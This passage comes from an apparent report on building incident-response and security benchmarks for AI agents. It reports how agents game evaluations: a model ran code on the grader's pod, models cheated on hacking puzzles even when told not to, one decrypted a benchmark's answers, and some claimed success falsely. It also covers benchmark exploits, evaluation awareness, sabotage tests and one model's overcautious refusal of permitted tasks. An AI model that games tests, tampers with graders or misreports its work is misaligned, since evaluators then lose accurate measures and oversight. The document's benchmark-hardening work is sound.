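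Wholesale renaming can also lead an agent that already knows the software to use old names or invent its own. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renamed 5, 10 or all 19 of a set of symbols in a library. With heavy renaming, the agent's output often failed to import, so the pass rate couldn't be used to tell one failure from another. Across 52 trials, the study instead recorded whether the agent used the new name, the old one, both, or an invented one. Many incident benchmarks run on public demonstration applications, and an agent that knows one of them could make the same mistakes with renamed services.

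All of these experiments involved reading or writing code, and we don't know how much renaming a host would lower scores in incident diagnosis. Still, the results support a fairly simple rule. A name can stay if someone could have chosen it before the fault occurred and it would still fit in a twin scenario with a different answer. Any other name should be replaced everywhere, including in logs and dashboards, with a true but less specific name of the same kind.

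| Name | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| payments-gateway | Keep | It describes the service's function, whether or not the service is failing |
| batch-7 | Keep | It suggests a hypothesis that could be wrong |
| Directory cert-expiry-014 | Rename to run-0832 | It contains the cause |
| Variable dataBadBuffer | Rename to dataBuffer | Only "Bad" gives away the flaw |
| Script break_tls.sh | Move out of the environment | Its contents would reveal the fault under any name |
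| Field "role: distractor" | Delete | No operator would record this |

Most descriptions can also stay under this rule. A vulnerability report or a maintainer's comment can remain if the agent would have it in the job that the benchmark imitates. A benchmark author who trims such text must check that removing the hint doesn't also remove a requirement.

### Keeping grading data out of reach

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents carry out permitted requests and refuse prohibited ones during long interactions. Its software removes the hidden grading labels, the ground truth about the attack and any secrets, then assembles the agent's prompt from system instructions, the user's objective, visible policies, tool descriptions, visible memory records, the conversation so far and the latest observation.

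A list of permitted parts is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a field that somebody adds later stays out by default. But the software doesn't check what the permitted parts mean. If a scenario author wrote "the approval below is forged" in a visible memory record, the software would pass it on, so step 5 can't replace steps 2 and 3.

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the builders write the opening query after verifying the fault. They describe the symptom they observed and leave out the faulty component and the mechanism. The agent also receives a list of the permitted labels for components and fault types, including "DBReadOnly" and "ServiceSelectorMismatch". A list that is the same for every case doesn't favour any particular answer, and it allows exact scoring. But it turns an open question into multiple choice, so an agent that would never have thought of a read-only database can find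 the idea on the list.

In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), the agent must repair a running application, so the benchmark had to protect its grading data in a live system. The agent works in its own pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together), with no general credentials for the cluster and no access to grading files. It queries metrics and logs through a read-only interface. Two of the three applications are public, so a proxy also blocks sites such as GitHub.

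Putting the grader in a separate pod was not enough at first. In an earlier version, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grader's pod instead of completing the task. Fu and colleagues blame how they built the environment, which left out required submission criteria.

Their task list also shows how easy it is to choose a revealing name. One task is named "seq-lock-leak" and another "distractor-volume-shell". These names are convenient for the people running the benchmark, and nothing in the paper suggests that agents saw them. But a harness that used them to name directories or containers would repeat the mistake of "cert-expiry-014".

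The instructions contain only the time limit, how to submit and the minimum needed to solve the task. Fu and colleagues also removed formatting and phrasing typical of AI-written text, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. They cite a result in which Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised evaluations with an AUROC of 0.83. A cluster of service-a, service-b and service-c would probably look like a test, which is another reason not to replace every name with a placeholder.

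### Hiding the injector

Tian and colleagues use two methods to hide the fault injector from the agent. For direct faults, such as network disruption, they run the injection software from a namespace the agent can't see and withhold its telemetry. As with the ITBench scenarios, the answer key must then name something the agent can still find, such as the affected service.

The other method is to deliver the fault as an ordinary change. A code fault in SRE-Marathon begins as a plausible new feature or refactoring that rests on a wrong assumption. One example is a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price and so rejects valid prices below one dollar. The patch passes the service's unit tests and goes through the normal release pipeline. Tian and colleagues reject any change that fails only on an input specific to the benchmark. The trace of the fault is a release, which a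 real engineer would inspect anyway, so there is nothing artificial to hide.

The agent also gets no notice when a fault begins. The benchmark wakes it every two minutes with the alert history so far, and it has to decide whether there is an incident. This removes the hint in a message such as "payments are down, find out why". However, it is a weak test of whether the agent can tell that something is wrong. About sixty faults arrive in an hour and on average around six are active at once, so an agent that always assumed there was a fault would nearly always be right. Longer quiet periods would make the test stronger.

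Incident-Arena has an explicit rule about how much access an agent may have to the place where the fault starts. Its designers combine three kinds of fault with three levels of access:

| Fault | Restricted tools only | Shell in selected pods | Source code and rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration, changed before deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runtime, emerging or changing after deployment | Yes | Only if the activation mechanism doesn't reveal the answer | No |
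| Image, a small change to code or container image | Yes | Yes, for inspection | Yes, for one service |

The condition applies only to runtime faults, presumably because of timing. A configuration or image fault is already in place before the agent starts, and the task is to find the wrong setting or the bad code. A runtime fault may need a trigger while the system is running, and an agent with a shell might see it in the process list. If the trigger were a script named after the fault, the agent could skip the diagnosis.

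A benchmark author can avoid revealing the fault by disguising the trigger or by withholding the shell from the agent. Withholding the shell is simpler, but it removes a tool that many engineers have, so the score measures performance on a more restricted job. Fu and colleagues don't explain how to judge whether a mechanism reveals the answer. An author could check by giving a model the process and file lists of the affected pod, without any symptoms, and asking it to name the fault. If the model can, the trigger needs to be better disguised.

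### Testing the repaired scenario

A text-only baseline and a masked rerun can show whether the cue is gone, but the author also has to check that the task still works. Fu and colleagues check that a scripted version of the correct repair passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. All 20 of their tasks met both conditions.

The script already contains the answer, however, so its success doesn't show that an agent could find it. *Cloud-OpsBench* therefore keeps a case only if the agent's tools can reveal every fact required for the diagnosis. An author who has removed cues should repeat that check, because removing a verdict may also have removed the last useful observation.

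Matched pairs, like the two batch-7 scenarios, are also useful. Asif and colleagues pair their attack scenarios with "safe twins", closely matched cases where the policy permits the action. Claude Opus 4.6 did something prohibited in only 4% of the attack cases, which would have made its caution look like good judgement if there had been no twins, but it completed only 74% of the permitted twins.

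Much of this testing could be automated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for known types of flaw, and then tries to build a working exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. In an extended version, a second agent patches the flaws and BenchJack attacks the benchmark again. This repeats until BenchJack finds no new exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

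BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Three rounds of patching cut the share of exploitable tasks on four benchmarks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them.

Those four were the easier cases. Wang and colleagues first tried a single round of patching on more benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and only four patches more than halved the share of exploitable tasks. Wang and colleagues then ran the repeated cycle on the benchmarks where patching had worked well. Others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly exploitable, and they attribute the difference to basic design choices, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. When removing self-labelling cues, it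 is also useful to search again after each repair, because a fix that stops one shortcut may leave another.

BenchJack's eight flaw classes probably don't cover a plain descriptive hint. Most concern scoring or the separation between agent and evaluator. The closest class is "answers shipped with the test", where the agent can reach the reference solution from its own environment. A broad reading would include an alert containing "false alarm", but the examples are answer files and public downloads, and the matching item on BenchJack's 30-question checklist is about files in the agent's file system. None of the questions covers whether the task's own text gives away the answer. The checklist recommends running an agent that submits empty responses, but that agent would fail the batch-7 scenario because it never copies the label.

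The exploit stage is more likely to find cues. An exploit may use anything that a model could observe during a normal run, so a script that dismisses every alert containing "false alarm" would qualify. BenchJack might write such a script, although nothing in its flaw classes would prompt it to. Adding the question "Can a model get the right verdict from the text it receives before its first tool call?" to the checklist would help. The easiest way to defeat such a script is to delete the whole alert, so before the patching cycle stops, it would also need to check that each scenario patched for cues still contains every observation the diagnosis requires.

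### Whether an instruction could replace the repair

Adding a line to the prompt is faster than rewriting hundreds of scenarios. Kouremetis (2026) tested this approach for the security company Dreadnode in *Every Model Cheats*. He ran 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt had no restrictions. The second included instructions to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The third included a list of prohibited actions and a threat of automatic failure.

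With no restrictions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis defined cheating as looking up published solutions or searching the test's own infrastructure for the answer, including failed attempts. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the first prompt (about 167 of 506) and 8.5% under the harshest (about 43).

That is a large improvement from a few sentences of text, and a benchmark should probably include them. But the scores still weren't comparable, because eight models passed some tasks by cheating even under the harshest prompt, which inflated their scores and not the others'. Four models cheated more when told not to, though with 23 tasks per model and prompt, some of those increases may be chance. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure.

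If anything, these results overstate how well prompting would work against self-labelling cues, because an agent can choose not to search for a published solution but can't avoid reading the batch-7 alert. Even for the web searches, changing the environment by blocking internet access would have been more reliable, because it would have prevented them for all 22 models, whatever their prompt.

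## Keeping realistic noise

A benchmark author could also remove the "false alarm" label by deleting the whole batch-7 alert. Both remaining alerts would then need action, so an agent that acts on every alert would get full marks. If an author deletes every false alarm, the agent can infer that any alert is real.

Deletion also removes much of the job. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022), a field study at Huawei Cloud, describes alerts that soon clear themselves, switch on and off, fire repeatedly from one rule, or spread to every service that depends on a broken one. "Alert storms", which the study defines as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour, came weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers interviewed said they found them very tiring. In security work, Begimher and colleagues made 40.2% of their cases harmless to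 approximate the mix that real monitoring produces.

*How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, by Shan and Ratchford of Datadog, describes a distractor that nobody planted. Datadog sells monitoring software and an agent that investigates incidents. In one incident, a program was falling behind on messages from Kafka, a message queue, because of a spike in the time it took to confirm processed messages. An early version of the agent found the spike in one of its 12 tool calls, but other results included critical errors in an upstream service, and the agent's summary named the wrong cause. A test environment that contained only the spike would not have exposed this weakness.

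So the batch-7 alert should stay as a distractor that an agent can rule out only from the evidence, not from the alert's wording. Three benchmarks build such distractors in quite different ways.

### Brief disturbances

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 failures in live applications running on Kubernetes. While the agent investigates, the benchmark can also restart unrelated pods, delay or drop network packets, or put load on a machine. These disturbances are minor and end on their own. In the experiments, the benchmark injected two at random every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

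Dropped packets and a wrong network setting can both make requests fail, and the agent sees no text identifying the cause. It has to check again later or work out whether the disturbed component could have caused the failure it is investigating.

Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, with and without the disturbances. Stratus is an agent designed for operations work, and the other two are coding agents.

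| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |

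Diagnosis scores fell by 10 or 11 points for three of the four pairs. The fall for Kimi K2.5 is small enough to be chance. Noise affected repairs less, because an agent that sees its first repair fail can try another. The exception is Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time when there was noise, so the 30-minute limit may explain some of its loss.

The transcripts suggest that diagnosis suffered because the agents, which Clark and colleagues call "greedy", treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. Several agents found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing.

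Ordinary flaws in an application can have the same effect as injected noise. In one problem, the frontend of an online shop lacked a required environment variable. Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit, Claude Code blamed the tracing system, and neither inspected the frontend in any run. In another problem, a database had the wrong password, and agents again tended to blame low memory limits. One agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause before settling on memory.

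Noise didn't always lower scores. On the 13 problems with types of failure new to SREGym, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 11 of 39 runs without noise and 19 of 39 with it. Clark and colleagues offer no explanation. The difference may well be chance, because 13 problems are few and three runs of the same problem tend to come out alike. Claude Code's overall drop in score with noise therefore came entirely from the more familiar failures.

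The disturbances' fixed length of two minutes may be a generator artefact. An agent trained on SREGym could learn to ignore anything that lasts two minutes. A broader rule of ignoring whatever goes away would work less well, because some real faults also come and go. In one problem, a bad disk returns errors only intermittently. In another, a brief burst of processor load causes a flood of repeated requests in an overloaded application, and the flood continues after the burst ends.

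### Harmless events that resemble attacks

LEGION's distractors are ordinary office behaviour that a simple detection rule would flag. Amouyal and colleagues simulate whole companies, including a healthcare network with more than 300 employees and about 600,000 recorded events. The simulator adds four kinds of harmless activity:

- work late at night
- logins while travelling, sometimes from an unknown device
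- operations on unusually many files
- several failed logins followed by a successful one

To judge any of these, the agent has to know what is normal for the person. The simulated nurses work almost entirely on site, while directors and vice presidents travel, so the same foreign login is much stranger for a nurse.

Some of the attacks look much like the harmless events. In one scenario, an employee who is about to resign uses valid credentials to download many files. Agents reached only 52% to 72% of the expected conclusions in that scenario, compared with 91% to 96% across the benchmark.

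Amouyal and colleagues tested five agent designs with GPT-5.5. The agents had to report the attack's indicators, which are its network addresses, domains, web links and email addresses. They found 82% to 88% of the true indicators (recall), but only 61% to 72% of the indicators they reported were true (precision).

Tripling the rate of harmless look-alikes barely changed these results. This was tested on only one agent design, at the healthcare company, where recall fell from 0.88 to 0.87 and precision from 0.69 to 0.67. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that adding noise doesn't influence performance.

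That conclusion is probably too strong, because precision covers only addresses, domains and links. An agent that mistakes late-night work or a bulk file operation for an attack may have no new address to report, so its precision would stay the same. Travel logins bring unfamiliar addresses, but they have the lowest rate of the four. The alert also names one employee, and most of the extra events belong to other people the agent may never look up. The simulator normally allows at most three such events per employee in each time window. If that cap stayed in place, the number of distractors may not have tripled for everyone.

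The experiment therefore can't show that the agents were good at dismissing look-alikes, but it does suggest that look-alikes caused few of the wrong indicators. The choice of model mattered far more. With the same simple agent design, precision was 0.75 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.52 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

LEGION may also contain a self-labelling cue in its attack records. One sample record of a planted attack has the description "New Authenticator app registered from attacker session". The simulator deletes a separate field of attack metadata before it fills the agent's database, but Amouyal and colleagues don't mention changing the descriptions. If the agent sees this description, it can tell from the wording alone that the event is part of an attack, however closely the harmless events resemble one. Benchmark designers who write careful distractors need to check the wording of the real attack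 events just as closely.

### Unreliable severity tags

Edge Delta's *Noise Bench* leaves the labels in place and makes some of them wrong. The model receives a batch of alerts with recent metrics, log patterns, the release history and a list of open incidents. It must mark each alert "page", which wakes an engineer, or "suppress". Suppressing even one incident that needed an engineer sets the score for that attempt to zero, and unnecessary pages lower it.

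A model can't simply follow the severity tags or reverse them. In one scenario, a misconfigured rule puts the top tag, SEV1, on 12 harmless blips. In another, SEV1 alerts that keep switching on and off need no action, while slowly worsening problems with lower tags need attention. One of those problems clears once before it escalates. Elsewhere, a completely full storage volume has only a SEV3 tag. But the easiest scenario has two real outages that are correctly tagged SEV1.

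The results from 24 October 2026 cover 34 models, each with three attempts at each of 17 scenarios. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Easy (1 scenario) | Medium (8) | Hard (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 100% | 100% | 38% |
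| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 62% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 12% | 12% |

The medium tier no longer separates good models, since 24 of the 34 passed every attempt. The hard tier still does, although it has only 24 attempts per model and GPT-6 Astra failed just two.

The hardest scenario has the best example of a distractor that no simple rule can dismiss. One measurement rises and then levels off safely below its limit. Another goes up and down, as harmless alerts often do, but its low points gradually rise until the system is in danger. The rules "rising means page" and "flapping means suppress" both give the wrong answer, so the model has to follow the numbers over time. Only 5% of all attempts passed, and GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass all three of its attempts.

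Edge Delta sells AI agents for this kind of work, and it chose the scenarios, the answers and the pass mark. It has published the tasks and the scoring code, so outsiders can check them. A more basic limitation is that the benchmark gives the model the relevant context, so it mainly tests whether a model can weigh evidence, and to a much lesser extent whether an agent would look for it.

One scenario also includes a monitor marked "[ignore]" that keeps firing. Real teams do write such tags, but no "[ignore]" monitor in the published scenario descriptions turns out to matter. If the data has no such case either, the tag is a self-labelling cue.

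### Noise in the surroundings

Even a good distractor is easy to spot in an otherwise empty environment. Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, reports that Datadog had this problem when it turned past incidents into test cases for its agent. Each case contains the true cause and a snapshot of the signals available at the time, but the early snapshots included only signals directly tied to the cause. The certificate scenario had the same selection cue, since only two services had any logs.

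The agent looked more accurate in these cases than in real investigations. Barton compares them to an open-book exam "with only the relevant pages". Datadog then widened the snapshots to include components that played no part in the failure but belonged to the same platform or team, shared a monitor, or had a similar name.

The team couldn't add the missing material to the old cases because monitoring data expires, so it discarded many of them and regenerated them with a wider scope. This lowered the pass rate by roughly 11% and left 35% fewer cases. Barton doesn't say whether the 11% is relative or in percentage points. The figure is also a rough guide at best, because the set of cases changed and the remaining cases may have been easier or harder than the rest. He says the new results predict how the agent behaves in production, but gives no numbers for that.

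Datadog's choice of neighbours is still worth copying. An engineer might reasonably check a service with a similar name or one run by the same team. Random services from elsewhere in the company would add data but not much doubt about which service is relevant.

### Scenarios with no fault

If every scenario contains a fault, an agent that knows it is being tested also knows that something is wrong. LEGION has this weakness because it contains only attacks. Adding control scenarios, in which nothing is broken, fixes this.

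*ORCA-Bench* (Gong, Choi and colleagues) sets 1,079 tasks in an online shop with 19 services. The tasks draw on six days of operation and more than 50 gigabytes of monitoring data. In most tasks the agent must trace one or more injected faults to their causes, but some are controls, in which it must conclude that there is no incident. The opening reports range from precise descriptions of a failing service to "users are reporting site issues".

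A vague report like that suits a control because it is just as plausible with or without a fault. Users also complain about problems in their own browser or network. "Checkout has been down since 14:00" would be a poor opening for a control, because the agent would have to conclude that the report was false.

Real faults in ORCA-Bench are hard to find. At medium difficulty, the best of five models identified every cause in 25.3% of incidents, and with the vaguest reports the best result was 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of incident investigations. These figures come from Gong and colleagues' summary for Traversal, another company that sells incident agents. The 40% figure covers only real incidents, so it doesn't measure how often a model invents a fault where there is none. But a model that readily names implausible causes could easily do so in a control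 with no fault too.

Controls also need distractors, because in a system with no noise an agent can report "no fault" as soon as it finds no anomalies. The greedy agents in SREGym would be more likely to fail a control in which pods restart and packets are lost for two minutes at a time. Because SREGym injects noise separately from faults, an author could create a matched control for each problem by running the same disturbances without the fault.

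A handful of controls would discourage agents from always reporting a fault, but would be too few to measure their false-alarm rate well. Even with 30 controls, the standard error is about 7 percentage points if the true rate is 20%.

### Distractors that nobody can rule out

Removing every easy clue may leave a harmless event that no evidence can clear. LEGION's travel logins come close to this, because LEGION records logins, emails, file access and much else, but has no separate record of travel. In a real company, an analyst could look at the employee's calendar or call them. An agent that sees a vice president log in from abroad on an unknown device can consider the person's role and what happened next, but it may find nothing that shows whether the login is legitimate.

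Begimher and colleagues required harmless cases to be clearly benign once investigated. A security engineer labelled each case and a second one reviewed it. The two disagreed on about 8% of cases and settled those by discussion. Engineers also rejected about 15% of the variations a language model generated, because the sequence of events was unrealistic or left too few traces.

Their results suggest that missing evidence may still have been a problem. The agent correctly dismissed 82.7% of harmless cases about misconfiguration but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute the weaker overall performance on malicious files to limited records of what happens inside individual machines. (The four category figures average about 69%, not the reported 73.4%, so at least one of the numbers must be off.)

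One check is to give the full evidence to two engineers who don't know the answer. If they can't agree, the author should add the missing record, such as an approved trip in the calendar, or drop the case. Some real alerts can't be decided from the available evidence, and a benchmark may include a few. For these, the correct answer should be to escalate the alert and name what is missing, because marking "harmless" as correct would reward a lucky guess.

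### Labels that are always wrong

Putting "false alarm" only on real incidents would still give away the answer. It would mislead a trusting agent at first, but, as with swapped labels, an agent could learn to do the opposite of what the phrase suggests. In the set of 100 alerts, putting the phrase on all 30 real alerts and no harmless ones would remove all 0.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.62 bits for the original label.

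Most agents wouldn't discover this in a single scenario, but they could learn it from training on similar tasks, or from a batch of alerts in which they check a few labels and reverse the rest. The same risk applies to subtler traps. Edge Delta plants an unrelated software release near the start of each incident to catch models that always blame the latest release. If the unrelated release always came last, a model could learn to blame the one before it.

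The misconfigured rule in Noise Bench is a fairer case. A model that notices that one rule's SEV1 tags don't match the metrics has learned something true about the monitoring system, and an engineer would use that to judge the rule's other alerts. Distrusting SEV1 tags becomes a shortcut only if they are wrong throughout the benchmark.

### Traps that look like traps

A clumsy distractor can also reveal that somebody designed the situation. An agent that detects this may infer that the obvious suspect is probably innocent, and may even look for the answer key. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a question's unusual structure as suspicious, identified the benchmark it came from and decrypted the answers.

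Models sometimes notice that a setting is artificial. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acted for five people in a simulated workplace. Across runs with seven open-weight models, the agent treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed in 90 of 350 cases (26%). Those agents deceived others about as often as the rest, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes planting fake secrets to deceive AI attackers. In 10 of 110 valid runs with planted material, an attacking agent called ARTEX described an item as a decoy or trap in its reports. It did so when details conflicted, for instance when a leaked administrator password failed at login. After identifying that password as a decoy, it still reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. Distractors therefore have to be consistent with the rest of the environment.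 If the job schedule lists batch-7's nightly report, there should also be finished reports from earlier nights.

A more realistic environment makes models less suspicious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a tool that has one language model simulate another's environment. Without enough guidance, the simulating model produced "suspiciously convenient" tools and tool replies that seemed obviously fake. Souly and colleagues built a version that closely imitates the coding agent Claude Code. In that version, every model they tested in both less often mentioned being tested.

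They also separated suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. When the simulated sessions involved ordinary coding tasks, the best model told them from real ones only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Sessions with an opportunity for sabotage remained easier to recognise in the same environment. By analogy, a distractor that would be bizarre in any cluster will still stand out in a realistic one. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that this will matter more over time, because larger models rely less on a test's format and more on its content.

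Making a test more realistic can change what it tests, though. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulated test and choose the most realistic version. They then asked the model to compare the finished test with a real conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the test as more realistic in 10% of comparisons before the change and 26% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%. Stated suspicion also fell, but the tests drifted from their original purpose. A benchmark author who uses this method to make a distractor more realistic should check that it still distracts the model.

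Suspicion can also lower scores where there are no traps. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tests a defence that plants decoys in software to waste an attacking agent's effort. Telling Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities it confirmed, even when the code contained no decoys. A model that has spotted one crude trap might similarly start to doubt genuine evidence.

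This evidence applies only indirectly to incident benchmarks. None of these studies varied how conspicuous a distractor was and measured the change in an agent's diagnosis. A benchmark author could test this by running a scenario once with a folder called "placeholder_data" and once with a plausible old backup, then comparing the scores and any remarks the agent makes about being tested.

### How often a label should be right

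Tags and colleagues' notes should be about as reliable in a benchmark as they are at work. An author can estimate this from closed cases with a confirmed outcome, by counting how often the label appears on harmless alerts and how often on real ones. In a constructed example, a team has 1,000 such alerts:

| | With the note "probably routine" | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 300 | 600 | 50% |
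| Real | 20 | 400 | 5% |

The benchmark should copy the two rates in the last column. The note is right on 300 of the 320 alerts that have it, or 94%, but that figure depends on the mix of alerts. In a benchmark with 40 harmless alerts and 160 real ones, the field rates would put the note on 20 harmless alerts and 8 real ones, so it would be right 71% of the time. To raise that to about 94%, the author would have to leave the note on only one real alert, which would make it much stronger evidence than it is in the field.

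Within each group, benchmark designers should add the note to randomly chosen alerts, unless the records show a pattern worth keeping. For example, if engineers write such notes mainly on alerts from batch machines, the benchmark's notes should also appear mainly on those alerts.

Wrong notes may be too rare to show whether the agent checks what it reads. A benchmark with 60 harmless and 40 real alerts would have only two real alerts with the note. The author can add 18 more, count each of the resulting 20 as a tenth of an alert in the overall score, and report the agent's results on them separately. This works only if the agent sees one alert at a time and hasn't trained on the set. Otherwise, it could learn that the note is often wrong, since it is now wrong on 20 of the 50 alerts that have it.

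The field records can also be misleading. An engineer who reads "probably routine" may close the alert without looking, which leaves it recorded as harmless. This makes the note seem more reliable than it is. Before copying the rates, the author should have somebody reinvestigate a random sample of the closed alerts with the note hidden.

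## Checking how the agent reached its answer

An agent can still get the right verdict on a repaired scenario by guessing, or by finding a cue that the scenario's author missed. The record of the run might show this even though the verdict won't. A typical record contains the prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls and their output, sometimes its written reasoning, and metadata such as timestamps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together the practices of AISI, CAISI and several other evaluators. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.

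Sometimes the record contains the cue. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages included a file path with the word "benchmark", so the model could tell it was in a test. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered this only later.

### Three checks on the three alerts

For the repaired version of the three alerts, an author can check whether the agent fetched relevant evidence before acting, whether its report contains facts that it could only have found by investigating, and whether the report repeats wording from the answer key. The author has to write down in advance what to look for:

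| Alert | Evidence to fetch first | Fact that only investigation reveals | Hidden label in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| checkout-api errors | Release history, error log | Errors began two minutes after release 4.12 | faulty release |
| orders-db disk | Disk-use history | At tonight's rate the disk fills at about 05:00 | disk will fill |
| batch-7 CPU | CPU history, job schedule, dependent services | The sales report started at 01:00 and usually takes 50 minutes | false alarm, scheduled job |

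Suppose an agent gets all three verdicts right. It reads the release history and rolls back release 4.12. It then enlarges the database disk without looking at the disk's history, and closes the batch-7 alert without opening anything. In its report, the agent gives the release number and the time the errors began, but writes only that the disk was "nearly full" and that batch-7 was a "false alarm, scheduled job".

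The agent fetched evidence for one of the three decisions, and its report includes a fact it had looked up for that same decision. The wording about batch-7 is more worrying because the repaired alert no longer contains those words and the agent never opened the schedule. The author should search everything the agent read for another copy of the label.

An agent can match the hidden label's wording without having seen the label. For example, an agent that has read the job schedule may well write "scheduled job" in its report. The check works better if the label also contains something that no investigation could produce, such as a random code. CausalGame's scenario names worked this way by accident, because an agent could not have arrived at "antenna_trap_simpsons_paradox" by investigating.

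Finding no match for a label proves little, since an agent can use the label and paraphrase it. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for refusals by searching records for words like "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but models refused in many other ways.

The facts in the agent's report also need checking against the tool output. In 39 CausalGame sessions, Chen and colleagues found agents claiming success for designs that fell clearly short of the target. GLM-4.7 declared its mission complete before seeing the result, which was 50.1% survival against a target of 75%.

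### Evidence before action in OpenSec

OpenSec (2026) scores the agent on what it fetched first. It simulates an attack on a company. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, and fixed rules govern the order of these stages.

The agent under test plays the defender and has 15 steps. It can investigate by querying logs or fetching emails and alerts, and it can contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting a user's account. It ends by submitting a report. Some of the material contains text the attacker planted to provoke a harmful action. Fixed code scores only the actions the agent carried out, so an agent that writes "I should isolate this machine" but doesn't do it gets no credit for containment.

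The evidence-gated action rate is

EGAR = containment actions preceded by trusted evidence about their target / all containment actions

If the agent isolates host-42 without first fetching trusted evidence that mentions host-42, the action doesn't count as evidence-gated, even if host-42 is the right machine.

The first results, from January 2026, cover four models with 40 episodes each. The fourth column below is calculated from the second and third.

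| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong, among episodes with containment | Evidence-gated actions | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

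All four models found the real threat whenever they acted, so a benchmark that scored only whether they identified it would have rated them highly. OpenSec therefore describes the problem as poor restraint rather than poor detection.

Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. This inaction is largely why it looks the most restrained of the models. In episodes where the models did act, their error rates ranged from 70% to 83%, and with so few episodes those differences could be due to chance.

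The results also suggest that an agent can often act correctly without trusted evidence. GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong containment actions for every correct one, so about 69% of its actions were correct, but only 37.5% were evidence-gated. If both figures pool all actions, at least 31% of its actions were correct without trusted evidence about the target. These weren't necessarily guesses, since some may have rested on untrusted evidence, such as a domain named in a suspicious email.

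Many of GPT-5.2's wrong actions involved isolating the machine that the attacker moves to later in the scenario, or blocking harmless domains with names related to billing or human resources. Some engineers might isolate the next likely target on purpose, so part of the error rate depends on a debatable answer key. That machine's name also always ends in "02", so an agent trained on OpenSec's 160 training scenarios could learn to identify it by a number that is only a product of how the scenarios were generated.

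The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they were. According to OpenSec's methodology notes, each reply had a limit of 600 tokens (word fragments), and the tester didn't switch on extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 used no extended reasoning. All four are also well behind current models.

OpenSec's rate covers only containment, so an agent that dismisses an alert as a false alarm without looking into it doesn't lower its score. In the three-alert example, the rate would not count the batch-7 mistake. To use the rate there, a benchmark author has to count dismissals as actions too.

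### Does the agent see the trust rating?

In OpenSec, every log entry, email and alert has a trust field set to "untrusted", "corroborated" or "verified". Part of the agent's task is to tell planted evidence from genuine evidence, so this field would be a self-labelling cue if the agent could read it.

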